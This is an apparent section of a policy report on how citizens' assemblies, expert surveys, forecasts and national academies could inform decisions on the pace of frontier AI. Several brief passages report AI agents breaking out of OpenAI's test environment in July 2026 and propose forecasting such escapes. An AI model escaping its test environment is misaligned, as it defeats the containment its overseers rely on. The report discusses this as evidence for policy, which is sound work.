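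Ireland has more experience with national citizens' assemblies than most countries but has yet to hold one on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in its first report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, the government instead planned a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026). The assembly was still only a proposal in November (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

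A global assembly is possible, at least on other subjects. In January 2026, 105 people from around the world began discussing food and climate change (*Climate and food from a global perspective*, 2026). Campaigners want something similar for AI. In July, researchers and charities asked the United Nations in a white paper to add a "citizens' track" to its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026).

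### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has long argued for global deliberation on AI. In August 2026, her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a plan in three stages, because she feared there might not be time for the slowest. AI companies would first consult people through their chatbots, which reach about a billion users. Smaller groups would then deliberate online, and finally national assemblies would feed into a global one. No court could enforce the resulting principles. She compared them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades although many governments violate it.

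Eleven days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly could help set the pace of frontier AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. They rejected the usual comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each player's best choice whatever the others do.

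They compared the race to a *stag hunt*, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but the stag then escapes. All of them would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

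The table gives each country's payoff, with the American one first. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters to the basic argument.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does what it expects the other to do, because slowing down is worth 4 rather than 3 if the other slows down, and racing is worth 2 rather than 0 if the other races. So the result depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China slowing down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A president who puts the chance at 60% would race, even if he preferred a joint slowdown to every other outcome.

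Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way for each side to verify what the other is doing, and a witness whom all sides believe. They consider the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised a start. But evaluators who work at a company's invitation and apply the company's own definition of risk could not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

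The argument fails if one country would rather win alone than have both slow down. Suppose racing while China slows down is worth 5 to the United States instead of 3. The United States then does better by racing whatever China does, getting 5 instead of 4 if China slows down and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China knows this and will race too, so both end up with 2. The United States would race even if it fully trusted China to slow down. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, suggests that he sees the race this way.

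There are two ways to turn such a race back into a stag hunt. One is to persuade the president that racing is dangerous for the winner. If a safe victory is worth 5 and a catastrophe 0, racing alone is worth less than 4 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20%. The other is to detect cheating early. Suppose China resumes racing whenever it detects American cheating, which leaves the United States with 2. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which is less than 4 when *d* is above one third. This works only if China can catch up before the American lead becomes decisive, and a lead of six to twelve months might be too long.

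Technical inspectors should handle verification, because 100 people chosen by lot cannot tell from a computer log whether a company has trained a model in secret. An assembly could more usefully decide how much risk is acceptable, and then judge whether the inspectors and governments have kept to the agreement. Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) argues for a similar division of labour, in which assemblies set limits for officials in advance and review their conduct afterwards, while people who can act quickly handle emergencies.

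Washington and Beijing are unlikely to both trust such an assembly. The organisers would probably need the Chinese government's permission to recruit members in China, and those members might not feel free to criticise the government. Beijing would see an assembly without Chinese members as another Western institution.

### Who chooses the questions and the speakers

Organisers can influence the outcome by choosing what members discuss and whom they hear. A poll on how AI agents should behave, for example, presupposes that companies will build them. In Switzerland, the professor who introduced AI to the members worked for the centre that organised the assembly. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this is better evidence that his manner was neutral than that his content was balanced, because people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out.

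Outside checks help guard against biased briefings and procedures. For the November 2025 poll, academics and nonprofit groups reviewed Stanford's briefing materials for balance and accuracy. In Brussels, a separate panel of experts monitors the content and procedure of an assembly of about 65 people on digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). For an assembly on the pace of AI, supporters and opponents of a slowdown could each approve the briefing, and members could call their own witnesses. Organisers could also run two assemblies with different briefings. If the assemblies reached opposite conclusions, the briefings probably determined the results.

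### Company sponsorship

A company that pays for a deliberation can choose a harmless question and ignore any answer it dislikes. The Living Library's *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* describes a paper by Malkin and Alnemr on exercises that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Landemore advised one of the OpenAI projects, which funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of consulting the public. She wrote that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

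Her own plan has the same weakness in its first stage, because the companies would consult the public through products they control. She acknowledged this, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values of AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. Chatbots can also change people's opinions by arguing openly, which makes them a risky way to collect those opinions.

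Universities can also have a stake in an assembly's results. The Swiss assembly, which EPFL organised and helped to fund, proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. The members may well have reached that view independently, since survey respondents already trusted universities most, but a critic could reasonably ask whether EPFL's role influenced them. An independent fund could pay for an assembly on the pace of AI, with companies contributing money but having no say over the questions.

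### Small samples and few volunteers

Forty people are too few to measure national opinion. Even a perfectly random group of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 points and a 45% chance of including no one from a minority that makes up 2% of the population. Deliberative polls do better, but not always by much. Comparing the final answers of the 202 Americans in the Colorado study with those of the 273 in its control group gives a margin of about 9 points. For the two groups from Colorado itself, the margin is about 18 points, although comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation would narrow it.

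This matters a great deal if someone reports that "the public" changed its mind, but less for an assembly whose job is to find good arguments and workable proposals. A jury of twelve isn't a sample of public opinion either. Members of a small group also influence one another, so one persuasive person can sway a whole table. Several assemblies working separately on the same question would show whether the result depended on who took part.

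Low turnout is harder to fix. Only 2.5% of the Swiss addresses produced a volunteer. The organisers knew who had a degree, so they could correct for education, and they could partly correct for politics. People on the far right of the political scale made up 11% of survey respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly (three people). But weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as unusually high trust in professors.

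People also drop out. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in a poll's deliberating and control groups completed the final survey. Paying members, covering childcare and visiting people who ignore the invitation letter all raise turnout. Compulsory service, as for juries, would raise it most, but few governments would force people to spend two weekends on AI policy.

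### Lack of legal force

Governments can usually ignore an assembly's recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to forward the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some of them, and parliament weakened others. Essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warn that participants have little influence unless institutions commit to act.

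Making an assembly's decisions binding would create a different problem, since voters didn't elect its members and can't remove them. A referendum avoids this by leaving the final decision to voters. In three German municipalities, assemblies drafted climate policies and residents voted on them in binding referendums (Mehr Demokratie's *2025 review*). The United States has no national referendum, so an American assembly would depend on Congress. More modestly, Congress could promise in advance to vote on the assembly's proposals within, say, 90 days. Members could still reject a slowdown, but only in a public, recorded vote.

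### Whether the wider public accepts the result

Referendums also show whether voters agree with an assembly, and the record is mixed. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly's members favoured legal abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66% of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban in 2018. But in March 2024 large majorities of Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care. Both originated in an assembly on gender equality, though the government had changed the wording. In British Columbia, an assembly voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system in 2004. In a 2005 referendum 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required, and in a second referendum in 2009 39% did.

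Members learn things that the public does not, so their views may diverge from the public's. Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the beginning. If members of an American assembly shifted in the same direction and decided against a slowdown, the majority of the public who want one might suspect that experts had swayed them. Opponents of a slowdown would suspect the same if the assembly favoured one.

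Few people are calling for assemblies, either. A British petition for an assembly on AI, whose recommendations the government would have to enact, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). Yet 60% of British adults surveyed that year felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI (Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). People may want more influence without having heard of assemblies as a way to get it.

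One answer is to let far more people deliberate. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of face-to-face deliberative polls. If it can, organizers would not need to train and pay thousands of human moderators. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. An automated moderator would make that cheaper, but someone other than an AI company would have to provide it for a debate about AI.

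## Expert surveys, forecasts and the test of scientific consensus

Members of a citizens' assembly can decide how much risk they would accept, but somebody has to tell them how large the risk is. The Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence petition that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, gives scientists and the public separate roles. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and can control it, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

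The institute had also organised the March 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and others signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but proposed no policy. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, placed the 2025 petition between the two, because it asks for a prohibition but would leave ordinary AI products alone. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that the petition was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

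More than 800 public figures initially signed a call to halt the development of superintelligent AI, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures. The unusually broad coalition included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. But most signatories are not AI researchers, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of what scientists think.

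### The poll behind the Statement

The institute published a poll alongside the Statement. In its summary, it reported that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute commissioned the poll and campaigns for AI regulation, so both figures deserve scrutiny. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results, from 2,000 adults.

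The 64% includes two groups with different views. About 30% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence. About 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Only this second group accepted terms like those in the Statement. If the 30% never change their minds, public support for building superintelligence cannot rise above 70%, however sure scientists become that it is safe.

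The 5% wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible". Another 11% favoured development through normal business processes, which is roughly what was happening in 2025. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was overstating when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because his figure includes that 11% and everyone who was undecided.

Before they answered, respondents had also read that superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits and extreme risks, and that many researchers expected a jump from expert-level to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. This may have made some of them more cautious than they would have been in an ordinary poll.

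The poll also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, followed by government regulators, independent scientific organisations and the companies. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about half of adults chose one of the two scientific options. Respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about AI preferred the companies. So there is public support for giving scientists a say, though respondents who picked "international scientific organisations" may not have had any existing organisation in mind.

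### What would count as a consensus

Under the Statement, the ban on superintelligence stays in place unless both scientists and the public agree to lift it. Either group can therefore block superintelligence, but the Statement does not oblige a government to lift the ban even if both agree. It also leaves out almost everything a government would need to know to tell whether scientists had agreed.

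The test of scientific consensus does not define who counts as a scientist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, accepted people with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. This made policy advisers eligible as well as engineers. A stricter rule might admit only people who have trained large models, many of whom work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group. A larger share of them supported heavily regulated development, so some evidently supported both.

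The Statement requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be" built safely. This claim is also hard to judge because it is a prediction about people as well as machines. A computer scientist might be satisfied that a method of control works and still doubt that every company in a race would pay for it. Judging that takes knowledge of business, law and international politics, in which AI researchers have no special training. A claim that scientists could test would have to name the method, the kind of failure and an acceptable probability of that failure.

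A test of scientific consensus must also specify what share of scientists has to agree. Suppose 90 scientists in 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 10 put it at 50%. Many people would call this a broad consensus that the risk is tiny, yet the average estimate is about 5% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%). A government that followed the majority would go ahead, but one that used the average probably would not. The better choice depends on whether the 10 dissenters know something the others have missed, which a vote cannot reveal.

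Finally, somebody has to certify the result. Whoever does so will also choose the experts and word the question, and either choice could determine whether the consensus test is met. The test of public support has the same problem, since support for stopping AI development differed by 18 points between two polls with different wording.

### Ball and Tegmark on a ban

Dean Ball, who thinks government should mostly react to problems as they appear, attacked the Statement as soon as it came out. He later wrote that he would have kept quiet if it had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the phrase "until proven safe" because he could not see how the research needed to prove safety could go on under a ban. He and Tegmark debated the subject on Shapira's podcast in November 2025, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

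Ball first argued that the law would be hard to write. A statute would have to define superintelligence, and a plausible definition might cover a system that solved the great open problems of mathematics and outperformed every human lawyer and programmer. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. Tegmark replied that the law did not need to define superintelligence and could instead list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Companies would then have to convince independent experts that their systems would not cause these harms, as drug companies do before they can sell a medicine.

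Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. He wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. Very few children were harmed in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better evidence, which supports his argument better than the figure he gave.

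Ball objected that regulators do not usually ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials require proof that a plane's parts meet detailed standards, not that the plane will never crash. Engineers worked out those standards over decades, and nobody has such standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that a company could estimate a risk without proving it to be zero. He said nuclear operators must show that they expect a meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

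Tegmark's two examples, drugs and nuclear reactors, rely on different kinds of safety evidence. Drug companies mainly use trials. If a test produces no failures in *n* independent attempts, a statistician can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Drug companies can gather that much evidence, at least after a drug goes on sale, but developers cannot test superintelligence this way if a single failure could be final. Reactor engineers instead estimate how often each pump and valve fails and combine the results, which works because they understand the parts. Researchers understand far less about how the parts of a large AI model produce its behaviour, so a safety case for superintelligence would need scientific advances that regulators cannot bring about by requiring them.

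This supports both Tegmark's view that nobody is ready to build superintelligence and Ball's worry about research. Ball argued that scientists would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, in a confined setting, to learn whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology. Tegmark pointed to biology, where scientists study dangerous viruses in special laboratories with advance permission. Several laboratories can get permission, so licensing need not create a monopoly. But it would still give great power to whoever issued the licences, and Ball feared tyranny most, more than defeat by China.

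Ball also returned to his worry about interest groups. He said he would not worry about the result if the nine justices of the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But a board that included union representatives might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start by requiring only a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government.

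By that point Ball and Tegmark were closer on policy than on the facts. Ball put the probability that AI would take control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if governments did nothing. Ball's figure equals 1 in 10,000, the yearly limit that Tegmark cited for a nuclear meltdown, so on Ball's estimate superintelligence might nearly pass a nuclear regulator's test. But a meltdown does not threaten everyone alive, and a society could reasonably demand a much lower risk from superintelligence.

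Regulating AI like drugs would also change Tegmark's proposal. FDA officials decide whether to approve a drug on the advice of a few specialists, without waiting for a broad consensus among the world's doctors or polling the public. Under a similar system for AI, an agency's decision would replace the requirement for scientific consensus, and the public would have a say only through elections. Ball remarked in his closing statement that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. Earlier in the debate, Tegmark had said that the Statement was deliberately vague, since lawmakers could fill in the details once enough people wanted a ban. He had already argued online that campaigners against child labour did not first define "child" and "labour".

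### What AI researchers think

Two large surveys give very different impressions of how worried AI researchers are. One is the *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Katja Grace leads for the research group AI Impacts and whose methods she defends in the group's *FAQ*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the other, by University College London, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

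| | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Autumn 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online archive |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% by the team's count |
| Payment for taking part | About $50 | None |
| Question about extreme risk | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similar | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
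| Result | Median of 5% (10% in one version) | 3% named existential risk |

The two results are compatible, although O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to talk of extinction. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction in the distant future may still worry most about fake news at the next election. The 3% also depends on how answers were categorised. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, separately lists another 4% who worried most about aligning or controlling AI and 1% who worried about humanity losing its power to act. Only 1.6% named the speed of development, and 1% feared that progress would slow down.

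Each team has criticised the other. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a suspicion that the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm. Grace replied that the London survey's response rate was 4%. That figure and the London team's 7.6% are both correct, because the team counted all 7,595 people who started the survey, while the 4,260 answers it analysed came from 4.3% of those invited.

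Low response rates matter because people who answer may differ from people who do not. At least half of those who answered the AI Impacts survey gave the risk a probability of 5% or more. Among all the researchers invited, the share who would do so could be as low as about 7.5% if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk negligible, or at least 92.5% if all of them were worried. The response figures alone cannot narrow that range, but Grace had some evidence that the true share was not near either end. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of people who began the survey finished it, and researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%.

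Surveys of people who chose to attend an event are much less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that an audience at Harvard put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at about 50% before the talk began, ten times the researchers' median. Specialists also choose which events to attend. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which polled people at a 2026 summit on existential security, noted that experts on AI's present harms were unlikely to attend one.

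Other surveys also show a divided profession. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were simply positive. In a survey of 475 members of the main American AI society, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing human-level AI directly. Respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey were mostly optimistic about AI as it was in 2024, with 87% saying its benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public.

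These results do not show a consensus that superintelligence would be safe, so the test of scientific consensus was not met when the researchers answered. They do not show a consensus that disaster is likely, either. The average estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 16%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The researchers also answered before AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and before AI began to do much of the work of AI research. Either development could have changed opinion considerably.

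### How well experts have forecast AI

Surveys show what experts believe, and forecasts can show whether they tend to be right. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts about METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how many hours a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the time horizon had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year, according to the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

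Forecasts in an earlier round were less accurate. The median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a benchmark of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later sets may be harder, but the forecasts still missed by a wide margin.

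The Forecasting Research Institute also put its question about METR's benchmark to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. The Mythos preview had already passed 3 hours on 8 May. The groups differed more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

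Some forecasters did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes that survey as a way to track the view that automated research will bring a surge in AI's abilities, and its participants tended to expect human-level AI soon. Attracting people with such expectations makes a survey less representative of scientists, but can also make it more accurate, at least while progress is fast. These participants would probably be the last to notice if progress stalled.

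This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that artificial general intelligence is decades away. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, provided that it comes this century. The definition was demanding: AI would have to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Respondents also had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that such AI existed, so they were in effect forecasting a consensus. Even so, people who underestimated progress over three weeks may well have underestimated it over 24 years.

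Experts also rate AI's future importance higher than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap widened slightly. The expert panel includes industry leaders, who deserve to be taken seriously because they may have seen unreleased models. But people who expect AI to achieve little rarely build a career in it, and those who work in the industry may profit if others share their expectations.

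### From capabilities to safety and values

An expert who predicts AI capabilities well may still be a poor judge of whether anyone can control AI. Forecasters can check their capability predictions against benchmark results within months, and enough of these checks distinguish skill from luck. Predictions of catastrophe can't be tested this way. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 5% and a calm one puts it at 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the worried expert had given that outcome a probability of 95% and the calm one 99.99%. These probabilities are so close that years of safety would not show who had judged the risk better. A catastrophe would favour the worried expert by 500 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of use.

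Experts could build a forecasting record on smaller questions than extinction. Before each safety test, for example, they could state the probability that a model will try to escape its test environment, or that outside researchers will defeat a new safeguard within six months. Those events happen often enough to score the forecasts. A government deciding whose warnings to trust would learn more from two years of such forecasts than from another survey about extinction. However, success at predicting small failures might not carry over to systems much more capable than their supervisors.

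A good forecasting record does not give anyone authority over values. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The difference may come partly from experts' knowledge, and partly from their higher incomes, their greater enjoyment of technology, or caring less about what AI might replace. Company leaders may be good forecasters, but they also have the most to gain from developing AI quickly. Predicting a benchmark result correctly would be a poor reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone else.

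### Consensus through a conference

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, help a divided profession reach more agreement. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguished between producing evidence, reviewing it and forming a consensus about it. He thought that many researchers were producing evidence and that an international report led by Bengio reviewed it well, but that nobody was working to form a consensus.

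He suggested three inexpensive trials for NeurIPS: a working group that meets all year, a call for papers that try to resolve disputes relevant to policy, and debates on contested subjects, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. Unlike the surveys by AI Impacts and the London team, the third would resemble a deliberative poll of experts, giving researchers a chance to hear the other side and change their minds.

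Bommasani chose modest subjects, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for a law to rely on and where to set the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a sensible measure of danger. Bommasani deliberately left out whether governments should regulate AI at all, which he thought depended on people's broader politics. His process would therefore not meet the Statement's requirement for scientific consensus, but it could settle some of what scientists would need to agree on first, such as which test results would show that a system was under control.

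The choice of NeurIPS is open to question because AI companies fund much of the conference, employ many of its attendees and have a presence in its leadership. Bommasani acknowledged this and thought that conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage it. That may be optimistic, because a conference cannot replace its sponsors and a large part of its membership as easily as a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else. An outside body could reduce the problem by choosing the questions and publishing the results separately for researchers with and without ties to the companies.

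Seeking agreement can also hide danger. Bommasani noted that climate assessments have been criticized for concentrating on the most likely outcomes and playing down extreme ones in the search for common ground. With AI, experts disagree most about the extremes. A report limited to what everyone accepts might discuss biased hiring software at length but barely mention loss of control, and a hurried minister could take that to mean the risk is small. Publishing the full range of estimates, with the dissenters' reasons, would prevent that mistake.

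A demand for consensus can help either side, depending on what is allowed until consensus is reached. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies for decades to argue that the science was unsettled, and cigarettes stayed on sale in the meantime. The Statement would do the reverse and keep superintelligence off the market until there is consensus. Governments that reject a ban can still gather evidence by requiring companies to test models before release, disclose the results and report accidents, and by protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. Trying to break a model's safeguards is often the only way to find out whether they work, but a researcher who does this now may violate the company's terms of service and lose access to the model.

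## National academies of science as advisers on AI

Governments have long been able to ask a national academy what scientists agree on. Congress founded the U.S. National Academy of Sciences in 1863. Its charter, now part of Title 36 of the U.S. Code, requires it to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report on any subject of science or art" whenever the government asks. The government pays the expenses, but the academy may not charge a fee.

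The US National Academy of Sciences is a private organisation that works with the academies of engineering and medicine under the name National Academies. The academies cannot regulate anything, so their influence depends on people believing that their reports are competent and honest.

### How the academies write a consensus report

A consensus study usually begins with a federal agency, which may be acting on instructions from Congress. The agency pays for the study and agrees with the academies' staff on a "statement of task", the list of questions to answer. A governing committee has to approve the task and occasionally turns a study down. According to the National Academy of Engineering, sponsors cannot suggest changes to the report. But they influence it through the questions they help set, because reviewers check that the committee has not gone beyond those questions. A committee asked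 how AI will affect jobs could not add a chapter on whether Anthropic should delay its next model, even if every member thought it should.

Committee members serve as individual experts and don't represent their employers. About 6,000 people volunteer for the academies' projects each year, and they don't have to be academy members. The first appointments are provisional, and the public has 20 days to comment on them, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*.

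The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) excludes people who work for, or are paid to advise, an organisation whose finances the study could directly and predictably affect. It also excludes anyone who owns $15,000 or more of the organisation's shares, not counting those held through diversified funds. For a study of the pace of AI, these rules would exclude OpenAI's current staff, Google's paid advisers and any former employees who had kept shares worth that much. A scientist who had left a company two years earlier and sold her shares could serve, but the report would have to disclose her old job. Someone who had publicly argued for or against a slowdown could also serve if he was open to changing his mind. The academies can make an exception when they can find nobody else with the necessary expertise, but they must publish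 the conflict.

The watchdog group POGO (2021) complained that undisclosed conflicts had compromised an academy report on drug prices, and that new rules adopted that September were still too weak. The academies have since revised the rules, but research funding still does not count as a conflict if the funder awards it on merit and places no restrictions on the work or its publication. A professor whose laboratory depended on such grants from Google could therefore help write a report on frontier AI and would not ordinarily have to disclose the money.

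The committee hears most of its evidence in public but deliberates in private, where members can change their minds without an audience. According to the website PolicyRisk, the members must agree on the findings, though any member may write a minority view. Agreement makes a report hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it also gives a stubborn member bargaining power, and the easiest compromise is often vaguer wording.

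Outside experts then review the draft. The National Academies ask them to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. The committee must respond to every comment, without knowing who wrote it, and one or two independent arbiters decide whether the responses are good enough. The academies eventually publish the reviewers' names but keep their comments secret, so outsiders cannot tell which objections the committee rejected.

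PolicyRisk puts the usual time from commissioning a study to releasing the report at 12 to 18 months. For a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, the committee reviewed about 1,000 publications, held three public meetings and 15 webinars, and wrote almost 600 pages (National Academies, 2017). If Congress had commissioned a study of the pace of AI on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for a slowdown, it could have expected the report between September 2027 and March 2028. Amodei's warning was about the next six to twelve months, so the report might have come too late.

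### Faster reports

The academies also offer quicker advice through rapid expert consultations. One of these, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), appeared on 24 June, four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the July break-out. It described AI as changing cybersecurity too fast for society's usual defences to keep up.

| | Typical consensus study | 2026 cybersecurity consultation |
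|---|---|---|
| Authors | A committee whose members must agree | Three named experts |
| Who answers for the content | The committee and the academies | The three authors |
| Sponsor | Usually a federal agency | A family's charitable fund |
| Formal findings and recommendations | Findings, and usually recommendations | None |
| Outside review | Yes | Yes, by five people |

The consultation carries less authority than a consensus report. The National Academies' project page, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), rules out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice. But Galvin (2026) wrote in the academies' news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "must rise", which sounds very much like a recommendation. Readers who see the academies' name on the cover could easily mistake three people's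 judgement for a consensus. The conflict-of-interest policy covers only committees that develop findings, conclusions or recommendations, so it appears not to apply to the consultation.

The academies can produce a consensus report quickly. In the summer of 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The academies began a study with their own money in August and published it about six weeks later, in September. The committee could work fast because climate scientists had spent decades assembling the evidence. A committee on frontier AI would have much less to draw on, and after six weeks it might mostly list what is still unknown. An agency can also act against the academies' advice, as the EPA did when it withdrew the finding in February 2026.

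### What the academies have done on AI

On 24 September 2026, with the dispute over a slowdown under way, the National Academies published a summary of their recent work on AI. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, listed these main items:

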